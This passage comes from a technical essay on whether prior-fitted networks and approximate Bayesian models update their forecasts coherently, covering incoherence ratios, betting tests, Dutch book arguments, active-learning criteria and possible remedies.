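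1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each round, find the average direction in which the forecast has moved so far, and stake up to half the wealth on another movement in that direction.
3. Run the round. The bet wins or loses in proportion to how far the forecast moves along that direction.
4. Reject coherence if the wealth reaches 20.

If the model is coherent, every bet is fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The experimenter can therefore check the result after every round and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate above 5%. To cover many targets, the test runs a separate bet on each and averages the wealth.

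The test takes a long time to detect small drifts, so a model that has not yet failed may still be incoherent. For the changed coin rule before any tosses, a gambler who already knew the direction of the drift and always staked the maximum would need around 800 rounds to reach 20. Nobody needs the test for a coin, since three forecasts give the drift exactly. The speed of detection depends largely on the absolute size of the drift and not on the ratio, so two models with the same ratio can take very different numbers of rounds to fail.

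### A network with a known prior

The most relevant experiment for PFNs uses smooth functions drawn from a Gaussian process, for which exact predictions are available. Reason and colleagues showed each model 24 noisy observations of a function, updated it on eight more that it had generated itself, and measured how its predictions changed at 64 other points. They ran 1,000 rounds on each of 200 tasks.

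They first checked that the ratio behaves sensibly, using *sparse* Gaussian processes. These approximate the exact solution by summarizing the data at a limited number of points, so the experimenter can control the quality of the approximation. With summary points fixed in advance, the ratio was 0.124 for 10 points and 0.012 for 24. When the model could choose its summary points again at each update, the ratio fell from 1.16 to 0.000005. The test never rejected the exact Gaussian process.

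A model that predicts accurately now may still update inconsistently. Before the update, the fixed version with 24 points made predictions almost identical to the exact ones, with a divergence below one billionth of a nat. But its summary points couldn't properly represent the eight new observations, so its predictions after the update were inconsistent with the earlier ones.

The comparison also included an incremental transformer neural process, an amortized predictor trained on 400,000 batches of simulated data from the same Gaussian process. Its ratio was 0.013, so about 1.3% of its average squared movement was systematic, and the consistent part of the movement was about a ninth as large as the typical variation around it. The test rejected coherence in 99% of tasks for this predictor, but in only about 40% for sparse processes with nearly the same ratio, because their drift was smaller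 in absolute terms.

This is strong evidence against one version of "one prior plus noise". The data came from a known training prior, and the network was reasonably accurate, with a divergence of about 0.003 nats from the exact predictions, but its errors did not cancel over its own updates. However, we can't tell from a single network whether other training runs would drift in the same direction. This network also reads observations in sequence, so averaging its forecasts over different orders might remove some of the drift.

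### Results on real tables

Reason and colleagues then measured the ratio on three regression and five classification datasets. Each update added new rows equal in number to a quarter of the training set, with outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions. The table gives the median ratio across datasets. A dash means they didn't test the model.

| Model | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
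| Exact Bayesian model | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Full Laplace approximation | – | 0.004 |
| Logistic regression with one best-fitting set of weights | – | 0.007 |
| TabPFN without preprocessing | 0.102 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN with preprocessing | 0.118 | 0.126 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.470 | 0.883 |
| BART | 0.710 | – |
| CatBoost | 0.900 | 0.273 |

The exact models never failed the test. The Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior over a model's weights with a normal distribution centred on its peak, came very close to them. One of the two TabPFN 2.5 variants had the best log loss on seven of the eight datasets. But TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of the Laplace approximation on all five classification datasets. On a dataset of vehicle silhouettes, for example, TabPFN without preprocessing had a log loss of 0.340 and a ratio of 0.142, while the Laplace approximation had a log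 loss of 0.449 and a ratio of 0.007.

Some of TabPFN's incoherence comes from the software around the network. By default, the program rescales and transforms the columns using statistics of the current table, so adding rows changes how the existing rows are represented. On a German credit dataset, this preprocessing raised the ratio from 0.071 to 0.425 and barely changed the log loss. On an Australian credit dataset, it lowered the ratio from 0.190 to 0.098. The ratio there was substantial without preprocessing, so preprocessing can't be the whole explanation.

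These figures for TabPFN are less certain than the others. Because TabPFN takes so much computation, Reason and colleagues ran it on one random split of each dataset for 128 rounds, while other models had ten splits and 500 rounds. The betting test never rejected TabPFN, but by the researchers' optimistic estimate it would have needed between 127 and 585 rounds to do so. For the other approximate models, the ratio also varied more between splits than the uncertainty within a single split would suggest. The exact multiples could easily change in a larger experiment, but a tenfold gap on all five datasets is much harder to attribute to the choice of split.

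BART, a Bayesian method that averages many sums of small decision trees, shows how random error can look systematic. It samples the trees with a Markov chain, and each update runs the chain again from a new random seed. On two of the regression datasets, the 100 samples from a run carried only about as much information as two independent samples, so the saved forecast contained a large random error. Averaging many reruns canceled their errors but not the saved forecast's, so the saved forecast differed from the average by a constant amount. Rerunning the sampler without adding any data gave a squared discrepancy 1.1 to 1.2 times as large as a real update did, which indicates that nearly all of BART's apparent incoherence was sampling error in the saved forecast.

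A trained network could have the same problem on a larger scale. The seed used in training affects its weights, and the resulting errors affect every later forecast. A BART user can rerun the sampler in minutes, but a PFN user normally has only one set of weights.

### Other evidence from approximate Bayesian models

A model can satisfy the martingale condition even when no prior would produce its predictions, so some researchers test for exchangeability instead. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed a measure of how close any prediction rule is to being implicitly Bayesian and applied it to several prediction strategies. They also proved that an opponent can easily exploit an agent that bets according to a rule that is not implicitly Bayesian.

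One of their findings concerns a common shortcut with Gaussian processes, refitting the prior's settings whenever new data arrive. Each forecast then comes from some prior, but not always the same one. Suppose a coin forecaster chooses between certainty that the coin is fair and a uniform prior on its chance of heads, using whichever gives the data a higher probability, or the fair coin if they tie. After one head they tie, so the forecast for another head is 0.5. After two heads the forecaster would choose the uniform prior and forecast 0.75, and after a head and a tail it would choose the fair coin and forecast 0.5. These two outcomes are equally likely under the current forecast, so the expected next forecast is 0.625, a large drift from 0.5.

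Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that refitting breaks exchangeability. Reason and colleagues found that it also causes incoherence, though the ratio was only about 0.002 on their regression datasets. With hundreds of observations, the best settings hardly change between updates. Refitting is the clearest real case of switching between priors, and it shows that such switching can cause drift, though the drift can be very small.

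In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) studied networks that have a prior over their weights. Exact updating is impossible for such networks, so they tested four popular approximations: variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG (which fits a normal distribution to the weights visited during training) and SGLD (which adds noise to the training steps so that the weights move through the posterior). On artificial regression problems and real image classification, the methods updated inconsistently, lost information from earlier data when data arrived in stages, and violated predictive coherence. Pituk and colleagues describe the methods as behaving as if they had received new data when they hadn't.

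Part of Pituk and colleagues' design resembles the rounds used for the incoherence ratio, but they compared scores on test data rather than the predicted distributions. A drift that improves some predictions and worsens others may not change the score. However, scores can reveal changes that matter to a user, which the ratio can't, because it doesn't use real outcomes.

Their result for the Laplace approximation seems to conflict with its near-perfect ratio on real tables. The difference probably comes from the model. Reason and colleagues applied the approximation to logistic regression, whose posterior has a single peak and is often close to a normal distribution. A deep network's posterior is much more complicated. Knowing which approximation was used therefore helps little in predicting the size of its drift.

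*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting as a failure of self-consistency under self-generated data. It proves that exact Bayesian updating never forgets in this sense, even if the learner discards the data and keeps only its posterior, and notes that approximate methods have no such guarantee. Forgetting in the everyday sense can occur without drift, and drift can occur without it. Exponential smoothing gives old tosses less and less weight but doesn't drift, while a PFN can drift even though it receives all the data at every update.

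### What the results rule out

The claim that a network's errors always cancel over its own updates is false, at least for the transformer trained on a Gaussian process. The results are still compatible with a weaker form of the first view, in which each training run adds its own fixed error to the predictions of a shared prior. An exact match with a prior was unlikely, since a trained transformer typically generates sequences that are only approximately exchangeable, as Fortini and colleagues point out. But for TabPFN on real tables, the ratios imply that between 4% and 30% of the average squared movement was systematic, which is too much to ignore when explaining how it updates.

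The second view can explain these drifts only if the network switches between members of the set. None of these studies tested whether any narrow set, with a rule for switching, predicts a trained network's drifts, so the evidence neither supports nor excludes this version of the view.

The third view is consistent with every result, mostly because few results could contradict it. Whether a procedure has an explicit prior is evidently a poor guide to how it will update. The logistic regression in the table has no posterior, only a single set of weights, yet its drift is among the smallest, while BART has an explicit prior and one of the largest ratios.

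### An experiment that would separate the views

Existing experiments usually compare one network with its own updates, or several networks with each other, but the views differ on how these two kinds of error are related. An experiment could measure both by training many networks on one known prior. Coin flips with a uniform prior are the natural place to start, because the exact forecasts are known and the drift can be calculated from three forecasts without sampling error. Repeating the experiment with a Gaussian process would test whether the findings hold for harder problems.

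The experimenter might train 20 networks at each of five sizes, varying only the random seed and the simulated data within each size. Half the designs should mark the position of each toss and half should ignore it. For every network and context, and for many orders of the same tosses, the error splits into three parts:

error = part shared by all networks and orders + part specific to the network + part specific to the order

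Averaging a network's forecasts over orders lets us estimate the order-dependent part of the error and remove it. Averaging the results over networks then leaves the part the networks share. The drift can be split the same way. If the drift after one head varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average over 20 networks has a standard error of about 0.0045, so a shared drift of 0.01 or more should be visible.

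Even if the errors are purely training noise, the shared drift need not be exactly zero. An error in a network's current forecast also changes how often it generates heads, so the drift includes products of errors. When each forecast is right on average over networks, with errors of about 0.02, these products change the drift by at most 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008. Training noise can't explain a much larger drift.

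The next step is to look for other priors. A small network may closely follow a simpler prior than the one behind its training data, as Wurgaft and colleagues found with urns. Its errors would then be large and shared but cause little drift. The experimenter can fit a prior to the forecasts in half of the contexts and use it to predict the forecasts in the other half. The same split works for a set of priors if the experimenter fixes the set's bounds and the rule for switching between priors before looking at the second half.

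| Measurement | One prior plus noise | A set of priors | No prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift shared by all networks | Close to zero in every context | Follows the fitted rule for switching | Any pattern |
| Forecasts in new contexts | One fitted prior predicts them, apart from noise | They fall within narrow fitted bounds | Neither fit predicts them |
| Effect of greater capacity | Errors shrink towards the training prior | The bounds narrow | No particular prediction |

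The answer may well depend on the network's size. The coin network with a single adjustable weight has a drift that every perfectly trained copy would share, because it comes from the shape of the function and not from the seed. In larger tabular networks, Hülskamp and colleagues found disagreements between copies that persisted with more training data, which suggests that errors specific to each network matter there. Testing this should not require much computing power. Reason and colleagues ran their Gaussian process, tabular and linear regression experiments on one laptop, and coin networks are smaller than most of the models they used.

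If the experimenter samples contexts from the training prior, the results will mostly describe cases that the training loss already covers well. The experimenter should therefore also test rare contexts and contexts longer than any in training, and report results for each group separately, because errors could look random in common contexts but follow a clear pattern in the others.

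## What the disagreement changes for decisions

If a doctor uses a network's forecast once, to decide whether to treat a patient, it doesn't matter what the network would forecast after more data. The decision can go wrong because the forecast is inaccurate, but not because it conflicts with forecasts that nobody uses. Coherence starts to matter when the value of a choice made now depends on a later prediction.

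### One-off choices

Suppose every action has a loss between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome. Let p be the exact prediction and q the network's, and write L_p and L_q for the expected losses under each. Let a be the best action according to p, and b the best according to q. The extra loss from acting on the network's prediction is

L_p(b) − L_p(a) = [L_p(b) − L_q(b)] + [L_q(b) − L_q(a)] + [L_q(a) − L_p(a)]

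The middle bracket can't be positive, because b has the lowest expected loss under q. Each of the others is at most the variation distance between p and q, which is the most that the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can differ between the two distributions. The extra loss is therefore at most twice the variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at most √(2 KL(p ‖ q)), so a divergence of 0.005 nats can add at most 0.1 to the expected loss. The derivation compares two predictions in one context and doesn't require the network to be coherent.

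The added loss can come close to this limit. Suppose the exact probability that a patient is ill is 0.50 and the network's forecast is 0.55, a divergence of 0.005 nats. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1, and failing to treat an ill one has a loss of 0.82. Under the network's forecast, the expected loss is 0.450 for treating and 0.451 for not treating, so the doctor treats. Under the exact forecast, the expected losses are 0.50 and 0.41, so following the network adds 0.09 to the expected loss. If failing to treat an ill patient had a loss of only 0.7, not treating would have the lower expected loss under both forecasts, and the network's error would add no loss.

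The error matters in this example because the doctor should treat only if the probability of illness is above 0.549, and that threshold falls between the two forecasts. Konek uses such thresholds in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* to measure how well forecasts guide action. For each threshold t, a missed illness counts as a loss of 1 − t and an unnecessary treatment as a loss of t. Adding up a forecast's losses over all thresholds, with some weight on each, gives a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. The weights 1/(t(1 − t)) give log loss. Training a network on log loss is therefore already a way to improve one-off choices, but it puts about 25 times as much weight on choices with a threshold of 1% as on those with a threshold of 50%.

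Konek argues that vulnerability to a sure loss is a poor measure of how well forecasts guide decisions. Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time, but gives both heads and tails a probability of 0.2. Changing both forecasts to 0.5, the nearest coherent pair in squared distance, removes the sure loss. The agent must then choose between an option that pays 3 after heads and 4 after tails, and one that pays −1 after heads and 6 after tails. With its original forecast for heads, it takes the second option, which is worth 4.6 on average given the coin's true bias. With the corrected forecast, it takes the first, which is worth only 3.8.

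The bound also does not show whether the training prior suits the real data, and it can be much weaker in a rare context. The bound is 0.8 for the earlier coin network that forecasts 0.90 instead of 0.50 after 499 heads in 998 tosses.

### How an update creates a sure loss

The trades that cost the changed coin rule $1.67 on a $100 ticket are one case of a general method. Reason and colleagues take it from the philosopher David Lewis and work out the most it can extract. The method works on an agent that will buy or sell any contract at the price its own forecasts imply. Suppose the agent's current price for a ticket is higher than the price it expects to give the same ticket after an update. A bookmaker then makes three trades:

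1. Sell the agent the ticket at its current price.
2. Buy from the agent a contract that will pay the ticket's updated price once the update arrives. The agent charges the average updated price it expects.
3. After the update, buy an identical ticket from the agent at the updated price.

If the current price is lower than the expected one, the bookmaker uses a ticket on the opposite outcome. For the changed coin rule, the forecast of heads on the second toss rises on average from 0.500 to 0.517, so the ticket should pay if that toss lands tails. Here are the trades for an agent with $61:

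| | If the first toss is heads | If the first toss is tails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting wealth | $61 | $61 |
| Buys a ticket that pays $60 if the second toss is tails | −$30 | −$30 |
| Sells a contract that pays the ticket's updated price | +$29 | +$29 |
| Pays what it owes on the contract | −$18 | −$40 |
| Sells an identical $60 ticket at the updated price | +$18 | +$40 |
| Wealth before the second toss | $60 | $60 |

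The agent holds one ticket and owes another, so it has lost $1, or 1.64% of its wealth, however the second toss lands.

This is the largest possible share under the D/(1 + D) bound given earlier. Here D, the variation distance between the current predictive and the expected future predictive, is 1/60, or 0.0167. The bound assumes that the agent can always cover the most it might owe on the contracts it has sold. Without that limit, the bookmaker could raise the stakes indefinitely.

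No other trades do better. Let L be the sure loss for an agent that starts with a wealth of 1. If we average the trades' results using the agent's own probabilities for the update and its updated forecasts for the target, every trade is fair except those on the target made before the update, because the agent priced those with its current predictive. The mispricing is at most D times the difference between the best and worst total payoffs of those trades. That difference is at most 1 − L, because the agent never ends with more than 1 − L and must be able to pay whatever it owes. So L is at most D(1 − L), which means L is at most D/(1 + D).

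### What an exploiter needs

De Bona and Staffel (2021) note in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that nobody can set up such trades against an agent without knowing how it will update. People rarely announce their updating plans, but anyone with access to a trained network can find out how it will update by adding a hypothetical outcome to the context and reading the new forecast. For a coin, three forecasts are enough. An update on five observations with three possible classes each requires checking 243 combinations of outcomes.

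The exploiter must also trade with the agent before and after the update. The agent must buy and sell at the same price, and it must offer a price for a contract on its own future price. In the coin example, total fees of more than $1 would remove the profit. A network that helps a hospital predict diagnoses doesn't offer these trades, so the bound is mostly useful for measuring how badly two forecasts conflict.

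Where trading is possible, a computer can search for profitable conflicts between a model's forecasts of related events. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns, then used linear programming to find the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. The search doesn't use the real outcomes, so it works on events that haven't happened yet. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence, especially when the events had richer logical relationships, and irrelevant details in the context could make it ten times worse. These bets don't require the model to update its forecasts, so an exploiter needs even less information about the model.

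### Choosing which data to collect

Incoherence can also harm an agent that has no opponent. In *active learning*, a model helps to choose which data to collect next, such as which of several patients to test. It has to estimate how much each possible observation would improve its later predictions. One standard estimate is the expected reduction in uncertainty about a target, measured by entropy (H), which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With P and Q again standing for the current and expected future predictives, and P_z for the prediction after an observation z, there are three common formulas. All averages use the model's own probabilities for z:

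- The *entropy form* is H(P) − average H(P_z).
- The *mutual-information form* is H(Q) − average H(P_z).
- The *divergence form* is the average of KL(P_z ‖ P).

The three formulas agree for a coherent model, where P equals Q, so researchers use them interchangeably, but they can differ considerably for an incoherent one. After one head, the changed coin rule gives another head a probability of 0.70, but its expected forecast after one more toss is 0.675. The value of seeing that toss is 0.009 nats by the entropy form, 0.029 by the mutual-information form and 0.030 by the divergence form. An exact Bayesian with a uniform prior would value it at 0.031. An agent choosing between the toss and a different observation worth 0.020 nats by all three formulas would choose the other observation if it used the entropy form and the toss if it used either of the others.

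Two identities explain the pattern:

divergence form = mutual-information form + KL(Q ‖ P)

entropy form = mutual-information form + H(P) − H(Q)

If the gap between P and Q is small, halving it cuts KL(Q ‖ P) to about a quarter but usually only halves the difference between the entropies, so the divergence form stays much closer to the mutual-information form. With either form, the gap affects the choice only if it varies between candidates. Even a small variation can then decide between two candidates of nearly equal value.

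Reason and colleagues use this to define a weaker requirement than predictive coherence. An agent is *action coherent* if replacing P with Q throughout the formula it uses to rank actions doesn't change its choice. A procedure that is coherent for every available update is action coherent, but an incoherent one can be too, if its incoherence is too small or too uniform to change the choice. If the agent would choose different observations under the entropy and mutual-information forms, it fails to be action coherent for at least one form.

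One experiment compared exact Bayesian predictions for a linear regression model with a *mean-field* approximation, which treats the model's coefficients as independent even when the data link them. Each version started with 25 observations and chose 100 more from a pool of 1,000, one at a time. With the entropy form, the mean-field model chose worse data than random selection. Its log loss, averaged over the 100 steps, was 0.270 nats higher than if an exact model had chosen the data, compared with 0.156 for random selection. With the mutual-information form, the mean-field model came within 0.008 nats of the same baseline. The two formulas chose different first observations in all 100 trials, and on average only 13 of the 100 points they chose were the same.

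A larger experiment compared eight approximate models on 1,000 classification problems generated by random neural networks. Each model saw 24 labelled points and then chose one of ten batches of five more points. The researchers evaluated every possible labelling of each batch, so sampling error can't explain the disagreements. With an exact Bayesian model, included for comparison, all the forms chose the same batch every time. With the approximate models, the entropy form chose a different batch from the mutual-information form in 26% to 80% of decisions, and the divergence form differed from the mutual-information form in 1% to 20%. The table shows five of the eight models. *Bayes by backprop* gives each network weight its own independent distribution, and *MC dropout* switches off random parts of the network to produce varied predictions. The cost is the average extra loss from following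 the entropy form when it disagrees with the mutual-information form.

| Model | Incoherence ratio | Entropy form disagrees | Divergence form disagrees | Cost of a disagreement (nats) | Divergence from the truth (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental transformer neural process | 0.010 | 26% | 2% | 0.0035 | 0.17 |
| Full Laplace approximation | 0.019 | 33% | 4% | 0.022 | 0.27 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.010 | 80% | 10% | 0.030 | 0.36 |
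| Deep ensemble | 0.018 | 52% | 8% | 0.038 | 0.41 |
| MC dropout | 0.117 | 54% | 20% | 0.056 | 0.48 |

The loss from a disagreement is more closely related to the model's accuracy than to its incoherence ratio. Across all eight models, the loss had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the divergence from the truth and 0.24 with the ratio. Bayes by backprop and the neural process had nearly the same ratio, but the loss from a disagreement was almost nine times as large with Bayes by backprop. The ratio helps predict how much incoherence distorts the estimated values of the candidates, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 across models on the same problem. Whether that distortion changes the choice also depends on how close the best two candidates are.

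Following the entropy form led to the better batch in 37% to 49% of disagreements, depending on the model, although its average loss was higher for all eight models. The neural process is the most similar of these models to a PFN because it is an amortized predictor. Its predictions were about as accurate as the exact model's, and using the entropy form raised its loss by only 0.0009 nats per decision, which could be due to chance. These results are encouraging for accurate amortized predictors, but Reason and colleagues didn't include TabPFN in this experiment, and the effects could build up over a long series of choices.

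### A contract priced at 0.51

The three views of an incoherent network can lead to different advice about the same choice. Suppose an agent can buy or sell, for $0.51, a contract that pays $1 if the second toss of a coin lands heads. The order-blind network's direct forecast gives heads a probability of 0.500, but averaging its forecasts over the first toss gives 0.517.

Under "one prior plus error", both answers are noisy estimates of the same prior's prediction, so the agent can average them, but choosing the weights requires an assumption about the sizes of the errors and how they are related. Equal weights give 0.508, so the agent should sell, with an expected profit of about a sixth of a cent. But the 0.517 is itself an average of two forecasts. If the errors in all three forecasts were independent and equally large, this average would have half the error variance of the direct answer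 and should get two thirds of the weight. The estimate would then be 0.511, and the agent should buy. In this example the exact probability is 0.500, so selling is right, but the agent can't learn that from the network.

An advocate of a credal set might instead keep every probability from 0.500 to 0.517. (The two-member committee described earlier isn't enough, since it allows only 0.500.) Over this range, buying has an expected value between −$0.010 and $0.007, and selling has one between −$0.007 and $0.010. Not trading is worth zero. There are several ways to choose between such options, as Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, explains. Two of them are enough to show what a credal set adds:

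- *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst-case expected value. The agent shouldn't trade.
- *E-admissibility* allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. The agent may buy or sell, and it may also abstain, because all three options are equally good if the probability is exactly 0.51.

Whether E-admissibility allows abstaining depends on exactly which distributions are in the set. If the set contains only 0.500 and 0.517, neither distribution ranks abstaining first, so E-admissibility rules it out. A more permissive rule, *maximality*, still allows it. Maximality rejects an option only if a single alternative is better under every distribution, and neither buying nor selling is better than abstaining under both. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares the same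 three rules and notes that all of them reduce to maximizing expected utility when the set contains a single distribution.

Maximin is easy to build into software. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) applies it to sets of predictions learned from data, in a version that counts only the part of each loss above a threshold. At one setting, the threshold has no effect and the rule becomes ordinary maximin on the expected loss. In the coin example, the maximin agent gives up the $0.01 it could have expected from selling. Its caution also depends on having a safe option. If the agent had to either buy or sell, it would sell, because the worst case is slightly better, and the midpoint would lead to the same choice.

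On the third view, the agent should first ask which prediction its decision depends on. If it will hold its position until the second toss, its profit depends on how that toss lands, so it should use the direct forecast of 0.500 and sell. If it will instead resell the contract after the first toss to someone who trades at the network's updated prices, its profit depends on those prices. They will be $0.70 after a head and $0.33 after a tail, for an average of $0.517, so the agent should buy. Both recommendations can be right because they apply to different payoffs.

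This doesn't settle the case where the agent can decide after the first toss whether to keep the contract. Its choice before the toss then depends on how good that later decision will be, so it matters whether the current forecast or the updated ones are more accurate, and only real outcomes can show that.

### Acting from an incoherent position

An agent may have to act before it can correct its forecasts. In the earlier example with three probabilities of 0.3, it could still price a new bet by Bayes' rule without increasing its rate of loss. Schervish and colleagues also work out the full range of new prices that don't increase an opponent's best rate of profit. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three illnesses, and the agent gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. These add up to 0.9, so an opponent who buys equal tickets on all three is certain of an 11% profit. The agent must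 now price a ticket that pays out if the patient has the second illness and is refunded if the patient has the first.

Write p₁ and p₂ for the agent's probabilities for the first two illnesses, and s for the sum of all three. If s is less than 1, a price x leaves the opponent's best rate of profit unchanged when

p₂ + p₁x ≤ x ≤ p₂ + p₁x + (1 − s)

In this case, x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. It is 0.4 (0.2/0.5) if the missing probability of 0.1 belongs to the third illness, and 0.6 (0.3/0.5) if it belongs to the second. Bayes' rule leaves out the missing probability and gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. This price always falls within the limits, as Schervish and colleagues show, and for a coherent agent it is the only price that does.

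De Bona and Staffel extend this idea to plans for updating, and measure the largest sure loss when each bet's stake is at most $1. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.4 to a patient being infected and testing positive, and 0.4 to the patient being uninfected and testing positive, but 0.9 to a positive test. An opponent can already make it lose $0.10 for certain. This loss stays the same if the agent plans to give infection a probability between 4/9 and 5/9 after a positive test, but rises to $0.23 if it plans to give 0.3. De Bona and Staffel recommend updating in a way that doesn't increase the loss only for agents that don't know where their incoherence comes from. An agent that finds the faulty forecast should correct it, even if another change would be smaller.

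PFNs don't update in this way, since they make each prediction afresh from the whole context. A developer could have the agent do the updating instead. For example, the agent could keep the coin network's forecasts of 0.500 for heads on each toss and 1/3 for heads after a tail, then use the rules of probability to calculate the forecast after a head. This gives 2/3, which is correct. But if the agent kept the faulty 0.70 after a head and calculated the forecast after a tail, it would get 0.30 instead of the correct 1/3. Either method prevents the sure loss, but the quality of the agent's later decisions depends on which forecasts it keeps.

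### What to do about it

Averaging over orders of the data or over separately trained networks is the easiest remedy to add to an existing system, though it requires extra passes or extra training. It improves accuracy, which makes disagreements less harmful, but it doesn't reliably make an agent coherent. In the experiment with eight approximate models, the entropy and mutual-information forms still led an ensemble of eight networks to different choices in 52% of decisions.

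A more direct approach is to change the current predictions so that they agree with the updates the agent might make. For a single update to a coin forecast, one can replace 0.500 with 0.517, which takes three passes of the network. This removes the conflict but moves the forecast further from the exact value. With many possible updates, each can require a different correction, so Reason and colleagues tried a compromise in their regression experiment. They made the mean-field model's predictions coherent for an update on a random share of the pool, then used the entropy form to choose data:

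| Share of the pool | Extra log loss compared with exact selection (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.270 |
| 1% | 0.184 |
| 2.5% | 0.133 |
| 5% | 0.054 |
| 10% | 0.014 |
| 100% | 0.002 |

Corrections over a tenth of the pool were enough to remove 95% of the extra loss, which suggests that an agent needs coherence only over a representative sample of the data it might collect. However, the model was simple enough for the corrections to have a closed form. A large network requires another pass for each simulated outcome, and Reason and colleagues consider exact coherence currently intractable for accurate models.

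For data collection, the remedy that needs the least computation is to replace the entropy form with the divergence form. The divergence form uses only the current prediction and the updated ones, which the agent needs anyway, whereas the mutual-information form also requires the entropy of their average. The much lower disagreement rates in the larger experiment support this choice. But a better formula can't correct bad predictions. With less noise in the regression data, the mean-field model's estimates of its own uncertainty became badly wrong, and even the mutual-information form did no better than random selection. Making the predictions coherent over 5% of the pool still brought the loss within 0.033 nats of exact selection, because it also changed the faulty uncertainty estimates.

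Developers could also add a penalty for incoherence to the training loss. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) argues that language models need such a penalty because even a perfect fit to their training text would leave conflicts between contexts. A text's style is evidence about its author, so a model can be right to predict different continuations of the same claim in different styles. But an agent that uses those probabilities as its own opinions will contradict itself. The argument doesn't directly apply to PFNs, whose ideal predictions come from a single prior and are already coherent. For them, a penalty would have to reduce errors that come from limited capacity and imperfect training. It would also add computation to training, since each comparison requires predictions before and after an update. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* predicts that a model trained on conflicts of a given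 complexity will become more coherent on new examples of that complexity or less, but not on more complex ones. If the same is true of PFNs, developers would have to train on updates as complex as those the agent will face.
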